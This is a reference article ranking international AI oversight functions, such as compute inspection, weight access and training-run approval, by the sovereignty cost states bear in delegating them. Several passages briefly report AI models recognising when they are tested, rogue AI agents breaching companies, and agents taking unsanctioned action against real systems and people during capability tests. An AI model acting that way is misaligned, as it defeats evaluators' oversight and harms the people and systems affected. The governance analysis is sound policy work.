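# Ranking AI oversight functions by the sovereignty cost of delegating them internationally

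## AI oversight functions and what it means to delegate them internationally

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) refers loosely to tasks that governments could carry out together, or hand to a common body, to track advanced AI systems and limit the harm they cause. Some of these tasks require very little of a state. For example, a panel of scientists can summarise published research on AI risks without access to any facilities. Other tasks are much more intrusive. Inspectors might count the chips in a data centre, or a council of governments might forbid a company to train its next model. An *oversight function* is one such task, considered apart from the body that does it. The *sovereignty cost* of a function is the authority a state loses over its own decisions, territory or secrets by accepting an international commitment to that function.

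Governments have reasons to keep most of this work at home, since cooperation is complex and costly, and *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* notes that many AI issues do not need it. The paper gives four conditions that still push states towards international arrangements: harm that crosses borders, companies that can move to where rules are loosest, governments with too little capacity to regulate alone, and national rules that do not fit together. Cross-border harm and limited capacity matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies build most of these models in the United States and China, while the risks are global. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess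 such a model, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), an expert group created by the United Nations General Assembly.

### From chips to release

An overseer can ask only for things that exist, so the possible functions follow from the way a company makes a frontier model.

Compute monitoring is oversight of the chips that supply AI's computing power, or "compute" in the field's shorthand. An overseer could ask who bought the chips, where they are and how heavily their owners use them. Because chips and data centres are physical, it could also send someone to look. Training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and very few firms can supply them. ASML in Europe makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, Nvidia in the United States designs the leading chips, and TSMC in East Asia manufactures them. The UN's scientific panel lists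 all three among the suppliers that hold 80% or more of their markets.

The company uses these chips for a training run, a computation that can last for months and adjusts a vast set of numbers until the model performs well. An overseer could ask for notice of a large run, for the company's safety plan, or for the right to refuse the run. California's Senate Bill 53 already uses the size of a run to define a frontier model, setting the threshold at more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as Schwab and colleagues explain. But a right of refusal goes much further than a duty to disclose, and the US federal government does not claim that right even over American companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order, signed by President Trump in June 2026, that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days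 of access before release and expressly rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance. If the US agreed to international approval of training runs, it would be delegating a power that it has so far declined to take for itself.

The training run gives the company the model's weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. An overseer might want to examine the weights because testing from outside has limits. For instance, researchers can train a second program to read a model's internal activity and predict whether the model is being honest. The UN's scientific panel observes that independent evaluators would need deeper access than they have now to check such a tool on a closed model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and a state gives up nothing by letting an overseer access those.

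Developers test their models before release. According to the panel, companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The tests are also unreliable, because models sometimes memorise published answers and some can tell when they are being tested. An overseer could ask for common testing methods or for the chance to run its own tests. American officials run such tests with developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary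 tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

An AI system can go badly wrong in use after its release, or earlier, during testing. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. An overseer could ask to be told promptly about such incidents. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

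The sixth and last function is not part of this sequence. Scientists can collect the public evidence from every stage and tell governments what they conclude from it. They need nothing from companies beyond what the companies have already published.

| Function | What the overseer receives | Point in the model's life |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Published evidence, and a mandate to summarise it | All stages, from outside |
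| Evaluation methods and joint testing | Agreed test procedures, use of the model, shared results | Mostly around release |
| Incident notification | A warning that something has gone seriously wrong | Testing and use |
| Compute monitoring | Data on chips and data centres, perhaps inspections | Before and during training |
| Weight access | The model's internals, or a copy of them | From training onwards |
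| Training-run approval | A say in whether a run starts or continues | Before and during training |

This list is shorter than the usual ones but divides oversight more finely. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, name eight functions that international bodies might perform. Two of them, developing frontier AI and spreading access to it, are not oversight. Another, "monitor compliance", groups audits, evaluations, certificates and licences together, though a state that lets an auditor read a test log gives up far less sovereignty than one that needs a foreign licence to train a model. Ho and colleagues concede in a footnote that how intrusive monitoring is varies a good deal, and they expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult.

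They also combine their functions into hypothetical institutions. One of these, an Advanced AI Governance Organization modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A government could easily want the standards but refuse the monitoring, and asking it only about the organisation as a whole would hide that difference. This is the main reason to rank functions and leave the design of institutions for later.

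### The bodies already at work

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI models, though their names vary by country. Their network, formed in 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, including the United States and the EU but not China, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by AISI, the British institute. The EU's member is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

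The United Nations' scientific panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and UN News (2026) describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory. Its reports inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 member states can discuss how to manage AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies, runs the Hiroshima AI Process, which includes a reporting framework for AI developers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, publishes AI principles and keeps a public database of AI incidents. China is setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

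Very few of these oversight arrangements can compel a developer to do anything. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Of these, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that carry out evaluations have the power to act on what they find.

### Coordinating, pooling and delegating

Suppose a company is about to release a new model, and a dozen governments want to know whether it can break into computer networks. They could arrange the testing in three ways, and newspapers might well call all three international oversight.

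The governments could coordinate by having each institute test the model itself using the same procedure, so that a result from Tokyo means the same as a result from London. The network's first shared guidance, completed in July 2026, serves this purpose. It covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings that make two evaluations comparable, ways to draw out a model's full ability, and the logs an evaluator should keep. A government that follows the guidance still reaches its own conclusions.

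They could also pool their work or their results. The British and American institutes did this in 2026 when they jointly evaluated the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger case, the network's third joint exercise, which tested AI agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, participants translated a common set of tasks from English into eight other languages. Singapore's institute ran the tests on two models. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators checked those judgements. Singapore led the analysis, to which all participants contributed, and France and South Korea also ran their own variations. The British institute led a separate part on cybersecurity. The United States does not appear among the participants,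 although its institute had helped to lead the network's pilot exercise in November 2024.

This exercise comes close to delegation, because most participants relied on Singapore to run the fraud and leakage tests. But no participant gave up any authority, and any of them could have repeated the tests or ignored them. The purpose was to improve methods. Seah and colleagues say that test results were not the main focus, and they identify the models only by letters.

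Delegation begins when the governments let a common body test the model on their behalf and agree to treat its findings as authoritative. Such a body needs staff, secure computers and a right of access to the model, which the developer's home government must let it exercise. The governments must also agree whether the body will only report alarming findings, leaving the home government to decide about the release, or make that decision itself. Both arrangements delegate testing, but only the second also delegates the decision about release. The EU's AI Office is the nearest existing example, since it acts for 27 member states, though inside a union that already has common laws and courts.

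The same distinction applies to the other functions. If two governments promise to cooperate on compute monitoring, they could mean that each will count its own chips by a common method, that they will exchange the totals, or that they will admit an inspector who counts for both.

### Where the computing power is

In 2025 the United States held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN's scientific panel, leaving about 10% for everyone else. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the same shares for May 2025, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives them for March of that year. All three sources probably draw on the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. China's share is less certain than the US share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* shows it rising from about 20% in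 early 2019 to about 40% in early 2022 and then falling, with a warning that the peak may only reflect limited data. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia.

Companies also own AI computing power outside their home countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and some of it is outside the United States. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 plans to build a five-gigawatt campus and operate it with several American companies. An inspector there would need permission from the Emirates to enter and, in practice, American cooperation to learn much. Third countries can therefore give or withhold cooperation, as can the places that make the chips and the chipmaking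 machines.

The gap between US and Chinese AI hardware looks unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Model development is also concentrated, though less so. In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

The functions that require giving up the most sovereignty therefore fall mainly on two states, the United States and China. A government with no frontier developer and few large data centres gives up little by accepting compute monitoring, weight access or training-run approval, because it has almost nothing for an outsider to inspect or forbid. Its signature is weak evidence that states will accept a substantial loss of sovereignty. If every country except the United States and China joined a treaty on data-centre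 inspection, the inspectors would reach roughly a tenth of the computing power in those 500 machines.

The remaining questions are which of the six functions states have accepted so far, particularly the United States and China, and whether practice with the modest functions or a serious AI crisis would lead states to accept the rest.

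## What counts as a sovereignty cost

A government that refuses an AI agreement on grounds of sovereignty may be worried that the agreement could cost money, expose secrets, help a rival, or take away the government's right to decide something for itself. Only the last is a sovereignty cost. The usual starting point for defining the term is a 2000 article by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal on why states so often choose weak agreements over strong ones.

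### From a lost choice to an outsider at home

Abbott and Snidal, quoted in Hathaway's *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2008), use the term "sovereignty costs" for losses that vary widely in severity. In the mildest case, a state gets an outcome on one issue that it would not have chosen. In a more serious case, it loses authority over decisions in a whole area of policy. Sovereignty costs are highest when an arrangement intrudes on a state's relations with its own citizens or territory.

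AI oversight could produce any of these. A government that adopts an agreed test procedure instead of its own preferred one loses a single choice. If it lets an international board set all such procedures from then on, it loses authority over the area. If the board's staff can also enter data centres on its territory, or forbid one of its companies to train a model, outsiders are exercising powers that people normally associate with their own government.

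Abbott and Snidal use sovereignty costs to explain the appeal of soft law, meaning commitments that fall short of a full treaty because they are not binding, are vague, or give no outside body the job of interpreting them. Shaffer and Pollack summarise the reasoning in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010). A precise, binding treaty with a court or monitor makes a promise more credible because breaking it has worse consequences. States tend to want such a treaty when cooperation is valuable and cheating would do serious harm. But it also restricts them in sensitive areas, so they bargain over it hard and at length. With soft law, they accept a less credible promise in return for keeping more control.

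Hathaway finds the definition too broad because it counts a different outcome as a sovereignty cost. By that standard, every international rule that changes anyone's behaviour has one. Hathaway prefers to count only losses of autonomy, and concludes that an agreement which gives no authority to an international body probably has little or no sovereignty cost.

Suppose two governments make a legally binding promise not to train models above a certain size, but appoint nobody to check. Abbott and Snidal would see a sovereignty cost here, while Hathaway would see almost none. It seems better to count it, because each government has given up its free choice about large training runs even if nobody checks. But Hathaway is right that disliking an outcome is different from losing authority over it.

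### Legal independence, exclusion and control

The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four meanings of "sovereignty" in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999). International legal sovereignty is a state's recognised standing as an independent member of the international system. Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's domestic decisions. Domestic sovereignty covers how a state organises authority and control inside its borders, and interdependence sovereignty is its ability to control what crosses them.

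A state can lose one kind of sovereignty while gaining another. A country with no frontier developer and no officials able to assess a frontier model has little control over what the models its citizens use can do, even if it is legally independent and no foreign body has a say in its AI policy. If it joined an international testing body and agreed to act on the findings, it would give up some exclusion and gain some control. It would also rely on its legal independence, since only a recognised state can sign the treaty. The United States would gain less from the same bargain, because the developers of many of the leading models are already under its jurisdiction.

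The sovereignty cost of an oversight function is mostly the loss of a government's power to exclude outside actors. How large that loss looks depends on what it is compared with. Krasner argues that states have never been as sovereign as some observers suppose, and *National Sovereignty in an Interdependent World* (Bagwell and Staiger 2017) asks what sovereign rights nations have when their choices affect one another. The fair comparison is with what a government would control if it stayed out of the agreement, which is not very much for most governments and most frontier models.

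### Losses of other kinds

Compliance can be expensive without imposing a sovereignty cost. Suppose an agreement required large data centres to keep detailed logs of how they use their chips. Operators would have to buy equipment and pay staff, but they would have the same expenses if their own parliament had passed the rule. If an international fund covered those expenses, the state would still have lost the choice of whether to require logs. Shaffer and Pollack make a similar distinction when they list lower negotiating costs and lower sovereignty costs as separate advantages of soft law.

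A state incurs a sovereignty cost when it agrees to give up the power to decide who sees a secret. The harm that follows if the secret then reaches an enemy is a separate security risk. A spy who copies a model's weights may do enormous damage but gains no authority over the state that lost them. Better safeguards can reduce the security risk without restoring the state's power to decide who sees the secret.

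Rivals also worry about who gains more. An identically worded limit on training runs might take the same authority from the United States and China while preserving the lead of whichever was ahead. The country behind would have a reason to refuse even if it did not mind the loss of authority. Shaffer and Pollack treat such distributive conflict as a subject of its own. In their main example, the United States and the European Union each used international rules to counter the other's influence in a dispute over genetically modified foods.

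A government may feel all of these at once, which makes its refusals hard to interpret. In a hypothetical case where only the sovereignty cost remains, an international inspector visits a data centre in Virginia to count its chips. The operator published the number last month, so the inspector learns nothing secret. The inspecting body pays for the visit, and a colleague is making an identical one in China. The inspector only records the count and cannot order anyone to do anything.

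The United States has still given something up, because a foreign official has a right to be in Virginia. *Sovereignty and Inequality* (Kingsbury, 1998) quotes an older definition by the lawyer Lassa Oppenheim, in which a state's territorial supremacy is its "supreme authority over all persons and things within its territory". The inspector is an exception to that authority. If the United States could turn the inspector away at will, the sovereignty cost would almost disappear. The cost therefore comes from the right of entry, even if the inspector never uses it.

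Oppenheim also described personal supremacy, a state's authority over its citizens at home and abroad. In AI, territorial and personal supremacy can belong to different states. At the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, for example, the land is Emirati and several of the operating companies are American.

### Delegation by consent

Hathaway mainly argues that critics of international law exaggerate these costs. States delegate authority by treaty, and no treaty binds a state that has not accepted it. States can also revoke nearly all delegations. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can withdraw, for instance, so Hathaway thinks they have not lost sovereignty in a meaningful sense. She sees delegation as one way a state exercises its authority, often to get something it could not get alone. On this view, the United States would be using its sovereignty when it agreed to admit the inspector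 in Virginia.

This argument is convincing when a treaty is signed but less so ten years later. International law binds a new government to its predecessor's treaties, even after a revolution. Hathaway, who also raises this difficulty, counted 261 entirely new constitutions among 187 states since 1960. Ordinary elections can create the same problem. An American president who favoured international inspection could commit a successor who had campaigned against it. Delegation makes this worse because the successor must also accept decisions that the international body has yet to make.

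Hathaway answers that constitutions bind later generations in much the same way, and that treaties would be nearly useless if each new government could ignore them. Both points are true, but they show only that the sovereignty cost may be justified, not that there isn't one.

The body may also go further than its founders expected. Hathaway's example is the European Court of Justice, which ruled that European law overrides national law, a principle that was not in the founding treaty and that many member governments opposed. Sometimes states allow for this in the treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote can change which substances the parties must control, and the change binds those who voted against it. If an AI body could update a list of dangerous capabilities by majority vote, its members could likewise be bound by changes they voted against.

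### The price of leaving

A government that no longer agrees with a treaty can usually leave it. Most treaties say how, and Hathaway regards this as the main safeguard for sovereignty, though some treaties set waiting periods or other hurdles. If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties by default bars a state from leaving unilaterally. Leaving can also damage a state's reputation, which may keep it in an agreement it no longer supports. The US Congress can also pass a law that overrides a treaty inside the United States, but the country would still be in breach internationally, and other states could retaliate.

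An easy exit lowers the sovereignty cost of any oversight function, but by different amounts. A state that withdraws from an inspection agreement can close its data centres to inspectors the next day, but it cannot erase what they learned. It also cannot be sure of recovering a copy of a model's weights, or regain the months it lost by obeying an order to stop training. Withdrawal restores authority only over future decisions, so it gives a state little protection when a single use of the delegated power can do lasting harm. Easy exit also makes the agreement less valuable to the other members.

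### Rules that may not suit tomorrow

States have reasons to prefer soft law that have little to do with sovereignty. Guzman and Meyer argue in *International Soft Law* (2010) that one reason is doubt about whether today's rule will still be a good one later. Most international agreements can be amended only by unanimous consent, so a single state can block an improvement. If the rule is not binding, a state with a strong interest in changing it can openly depart from it with less damage to its reputation, and the others can then decide whether to follow.

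Their example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 states with non-binding guidelines on nuclear exports. The guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India, whose 1974 nuclear explosion had prompted the group's creation. In 2005–2006 the United States negotiated a nuclear deal with India without going to the group first. Many members objected, but the group gave way and permitted the trade in September 2008.

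Guzman and Meyer expect states to choose soft law for this reason when three conditions hold: the states doubt that the present rule will last, they doubt that they could renegotiate it, and one state or a small group can lead the others to a new rule. AI meets the first condition because technical progress can make a rule outdated. A rule tied to the size of a training run, as in California's law, would no longer cover the models it was written for if developers learned to get the same abilities from smaller runs. The second condition is likely to hold in any large group of states, or between two states that distrust each other.

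The third is more doubtful. The United States could probably lead its allies to a new rule, but China seems unlikely to follow. Each country might announce its own revision, and Guzman and Meyer warn that cooperation can break down when several states do this. Lower penalties also weaken the deterrent against ordinary cheating. The speed of change in AI is therefore a good reason for soft rules among allies but a weaker one between rivals, who have more to fear from each other's flexibility.

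Soft law may also be enough because nobody has a reason to cheat. Guzman and Meyer mention a memorandum under which 27 maritime authorities inspect ships by common procedures. The AI safety institutes' shared testing guidance looks similar, because each institute benefits from being able to compare its results with the others'. We can therefore infer little about the sovereignty cost of a binding version from the fact that the guidance is voluntary.

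### Fact or perception

Abbott and Snidal set aside the dispute over what sovereignty is and rely on the fact that states often perceive international law as infringing on it. That is reasonable for explaining what states do, but perceptions can be poor guides to what an agreement takes away. Jackson (2003), in *Sovereignty-Modern*, observes that the concept remains central to thinking about international law, though critics have discredited the traditional version in many ways. According to a Brookings book on American sovereignty (2017), the shrillest voices get the most attention and typically exaggerate the costs of global integration.

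Perceptions of sovereignty cost also change with governments. The United States signed the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. In 2002, under a new president, it announced that it would not join, although the court's powers under the treaty had not changed.

A sovereignty cost has a factual part and a political part. Anyone can read in an agreement whether inspectors may enter, whether the host may refuse them, whether the international body can give orders and how long it takes to leave. The government in office judges how much those rights matter. A ranking of oversight functions should rest on the rights, partly because they don't change when a new government is elected. If a function's sovereignty cost were instead judged by whether states refuse it, the claim that states first accept the functions with the lowest sovereignty cost would be true by definition.

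A country may agree to delegate a function despite a high sovereignty cost because refusing would leave it worse off. Hathaway cites the political scientist Lloyd Gruber's argument that Mexico joined the North American Free Trade Agreement because the earlier deal between Canada and the United States had made staying outside worse. Similarly, a country that depends on American chips might accept American terms for monitoring them.

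The rights that functions give outsiders are not always enough to rank them. If one function gives outsiders every right that another does and more, it has the higher sovereignty cost, whoever is in office. But one function might let an inspector enter a data centre without giving orders, while another lets a foreign council veto a training run without ever visiting. A government that cares most about its territory might find the inspector worse, while one that cares most about its freedom to develop AI would find the council worse. Neither could show from the text of the two agreements that its ranking was right.

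## Measuring the cost and ordering the functions

A measure of sovereignty cost must cover both an inspector's right to enter a data centre and a council's right to veto a training run so that the two can be compared. Political scientists already have a method for describing international commitments along several dimensions. It is a good starting point, but it needs two changes to suit AI oversight.

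### Obligation, precision and delegation

The scheme comes from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which uses three dimensions to assess how far a commitment between states resembles law. *Obligation* is how far the commitment legally binds states. *Precision* is how unambiguously the rules define what states must, may or must not do. *Delegation* is how much authority third parties have to implement, interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

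Legal obligation is a matter of degree. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects a mission's archives at all times and in all places, is at the top of the scale. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is at the bottom, because its signatories specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. Many commitments fall in between. The UN climate convention requires governments to act, but lets them consider their own priorities and circumstances first. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A duty to admit AI inspectors could have the same clause, which would make it legally binding but fairly easy to escape.

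Abbott and colleagues illustrate precision by contrasting "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" with "do not drive recklessly". A driver can check the first against a speedometer, while the second means little until someone applies it to a particular case. Treaties contain both kinds of rule. A side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement required its members to "provide for high labor standards", which leaves them wide discretion. In AI, a duty to report every training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be precise, unlike a duty to report dangerous runs.

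Delegation has two scales, one for resolving disputes and one for making and carrying out rules. The dispute scale rises from political bargaining through mediation and arbitration to courts with binding rulings. According to Abbott and colleagues, the rule scale rises from only a forum for negotiation, through recommendations, monitoring and shared technical standards, to binding regulations and central enforcement.

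The dimensions can vary independently. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. Abbott and colleagues list the eight possible combinations of high and low scores, roughly from most to least legalised, giving obligation the most weight and precision the least. They warn against reading the list as a strict order. Agenda 21, a detailed UN programme for sustainable development, is not binding, though UN agencies help to carry it out. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is binding, but it is vague and has no independent body to apply it. High and low scores leave out the details needed to tell which of the two is more legalised.

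### What access adds and why precision drops out

Legalisation is not the same as sovereignty cost, and using the first to measure the second creates two problems.

The three dimensions leave out *access*, meaning what outsiders get to see or handle. Suppose two officials of an international body each have a mandate to monitor AI companies and report in confidence. One reads what the companies publish, while the other examines a model's weights in a locked room on the company's premises. They have the same formal authority, and confidential monitoring is only the third step from the bottom of the rule-making scale. But the second official has reached much further into what the state controls.

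States can also grant access without delegating anything. When British officials test an American model by arrangement with the American government, no third party gains authority over either country. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define delegation as a grant of authority by two or more states to an international body, so a visit by a rival's own inspectors would not count. But they do treat access as part of the cost of delegating. They describe monitoring as ranging from voluntary reports to mandatory on-site inspection, and as more likely to reduce a state's autonomy when it physically intrudes on the state's territory.

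The other problem is that precision can raise or lower the sovereignty cost. Suppose two governments promise not to carry out "unsafe" training runs and appoint nobody to interpret the word. Each will interpret it for itself, probably leniently. A precise rule would take away that freedom and so raise the sovereignty cost. Now suppose they give an international board the power to stop unsafe runs. The board can then decide what the vague word means, so a precise definition would protect the governments. Abbott and colleagues describe a real case from the 1998 conference on the charter of the International Criminal Court, where the United States called for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" because it wanted to avoid any broad delegation.

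Bradley and Kelley reach the same conclusion in their analysis of delegation. The UN Security Council is powerful partly because it can act against a "threat to the peace" and judges for itself what qualifies. Their exceptions include the International Criminal Court, which has fairly precise powers but still involves a high level of delegation because of its subject matter. Because precision has such mixed effects, adding a precision score to the others would mislead more often than it helped. Precision should instead be assessed separately for each agreement, starting with who gets to interpret the rules.

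### Scoring eight functions

That leaves three dimensions, which are obligation, delegation and access. The scores below are this reference's own illustration and not an established index.

| Score | Obligation | Delegation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Public information |
| 1 | Political promise | A body reports | Disclosures the state or company chooses |
| 2 | Legal duty | A body inspects | Controlled access to facilities or systems |
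| 3 | – | A body decides | Weights or code |

A function can take many forms, so each score has to refer to a particular version. The table below splits two of the six oversight functions. It separates agreeing on test methods from testing a model together, and declaring chips from letting someone count them.

| Function, in the version scored | Obligation | Delegation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
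| Sharing test methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scientific assessment | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Promised incident alerts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint testing with controlled model access | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Declaring chips to an international body | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| On-site compute inspection | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inspectors' access to weights | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Approval of training runs on documents | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Scientific assessment scores 1 for delegation because governments ask a common panel to report, but they make no commitments and give the panel no access. Joint testing scores 0 for delegation because the governments do the work themselves, but 2 for access because foreign officials use a model under controlled conditions. In the last row, the body that approves training runs can forbid a run, but it sees only the paperwork the developer submits.

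One function has a lower sovereignty cost than another if it scores no higher on any of the three measures and lower on at least one. In symbols, (*o*, *d*, *a*) ranks below (*o*′, *d*′, *a*′) if *o* ≤ *o*′, *d* ≤ *d*′ and *a* ≤ *a*′, with at least one inequality strict. This is a partial order, so it may leave some pairs unranked.

The eight functions form 28 pairs, and the rule determines which function has the lower sovereignty cost in 22 of them. Sharing test methods has a lower cost than each of the other seven functions. Scientific assessment is lower than the four functions that involve a legal duty, and promised incident alerts are lower than those four and joint testing. Joint testing is lower than compute inspection and weight access. Declaring chips is lower than compute inspection, weight access and training-run approval. Compute inspection is lower than weight access.

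These 22 results do not depend on how much a government cares about each dimension, only on the assumption that more obligation, more delegation and more access each add to the sovereignty cost. A government that strongly objects to foreign inspectors and one that strongly objects to foreign vetoes would both find on-site inspection costlier than declaring chips, because inspection involves more delegation and more access under the same legal duty.

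### The six pairs without an order

In the remaining pairs, each function is higher than the other on at least one score.

| First function | Second function | First is higher on | Second is higher on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Promised incident alerts | Delegation | Obligation, access |
| Scientific assessment | Joint testing | Delegation | Obligation, access |
| Joint testing | Declaring chips | Access | Obligation, delegation |
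| Joint testing | Training-run approval | Access | Obligation, delegation |
| On-site compute inspection | Training-run approval | Access | Delegation |
| Inspectors' access to weights | Training-run approval | Access | Delegation |

Some of these gaps matter more than others. Few governments would care whether a scientific panel or a promise of incident alerts has the higher sovereignty cost, because both costs are low. But a government would probably rank the sovereignty cost of a foreign veto over training well above that of a joint test it could cancel at short notice, even though the test gives outsiders more access. The rule cannot confirm that ranking because it does not specify how to weigh delegation against access.

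The last two pairs are harder to order because they compare training-run approval with the two most intrusive forms of inspection, and informed people could easily disagree about them. An official responsible for protecting secrets might prefer to send documents to a council rather than let anyone near the weights. An official responsible for keeping up with a rival might prefer inspection, since an inspector can look at a model without delaying the next one.

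The order of the functions depends on how much each of the three scores counts, and a reader who saw only the totals would not know that anyone had chosen the weights. If the scores are simply added, weight access ranks highest at 7, and compute inspection and training-run approval tie at 6. The tie is not evidence that these two functions have the same sovereignty cost, because adding the scores treats one step of access as equal to one step of delegation, and nothing in the scales supports that. If delegation counts three times as much as the other dimensions, approval ranks highest at 12, followed by weight access at 11 and compute inspection at 10. If access counts double instead, weight access ranks highest at 10, followed by compute inspection at 8 and approval at 7.

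Even the steps within one scale are unequal. On the delegation scale, moving from 2 to 3 gives an inspector the power to make decisions, which is probably a much larger change than moving from 0 to 1, where a panel starts to write reports. The numbers show only order, so they should not be added together.

The scores also depend on the design of the agreement. If governments turned the promise to send incident alerts into a legal duty, the obligation score for alerts would rise to 2. The sovereignty cost of alerts would then no longer be clearly lower than that of joint testing, and the number of ordered pairs would fall to 21.

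Changes to training-run approval have the opposite effect. If the council could send inspectors to check the developer's documents, approval would score 2 for access and have a higher sovereignty cost than compute inspection. If the inspectors could also examine weights, approval would score 3 for access and have the highest sovereignty cost in the table. The uncertainty at the top of the ranking therefore comes partly from scoring a council that doesn't check what developers tell it. Rival governments may not accept such a council, because a developer could describe a smaller or safer run than the one it was carrying out.

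Two agreements with the same scores may still differ in sovereignty cost, because the scoring separates the content of a rule from its legal form, as Abbott and colleagues deliberately do. A council that reviews one training run a year would get the same 3 for delegation as one that reviews hundreds. Bradley and Kelley also consider the independence of the international body, which depends on its voting rules, its funding, how closely states supervise it and how easily they can leave. Under the convention that bans landmines, for instance, a majority of the members can send a fact-finding mission to a country, which must admit it, subject to some limits. An AI inspectorate that needed the host's consent for every visit would have a much lower sovereignty cost than one with that power.

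### Sorting by benefit

Ranking functions by sovereignty cost helps predict which ones states might agree to delegate, but it does not show which are worth delegating. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* sorts policy areas by benefit instead. It assesses how strongly four conditions, such as cross-border harm, favour international action in each of nine areas.

Five areas show strong benefits from internationalisation: oversight of companies that provide computing power, content provenance (establishing where a text or image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring, and protocols for managing risk. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the provenance of training data, chip distribution, and reducing bias. A summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partners in the work, recommends governing those four nationally or with less internationalisation,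 as *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* sets out.

The two kinds of ranking work best together. Model evaluations and incident monitoring have strong benefits, and states can start on both while giving up little sovereignty, by sharing test methods and promising to alert each other, so both are obvious early candidates. Oversight of compute providers also has strong benefits, but its sovereignty cost depends heavily on how states do it. Governments could each apply the same rules to their own providers, require declarations to a common body, or admit inspectors. Placing the whole area in the high-benefit group does not show which of these options is worth its sovereignty cost.

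International coordination has drawbacks even where its benefits are strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, gives the same four reasons for coordination but also lists three drawbacks. It constrains national sovereignty, which is the only sovereignty cost of the three, leaves fewer chances to experiment with different regulations, and requires long negotiations among countries with different priorities.

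### A narrow binding core

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published by the ICT4Peace Foundation, proposes dividing AI governance into three layers according to the size of the danger. A narrow binding agreement would cover extreme cross-border risks: loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. States would cooperate voluntarily on test methods, formats for reporting incidents and standards for documenting models. Everything else, including rules on deployment, content, data and industrial policy, would remain entirely national.

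The precedent is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments kept separate banking rules but agreed on tougher standards for the few banks whose failure would endanger the global system. They identified those banks by combining measures such as size with judgement about how easily others could replace them. For AI, Stauffacher suggests combining a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> training operations with demonstrated capability well beyond the previous state of the art. The lower figure is ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Since better algorithms make computing power a weaker guide to capability, the threshold would need regular review, which the paper assigns to the UN's scientific panel.

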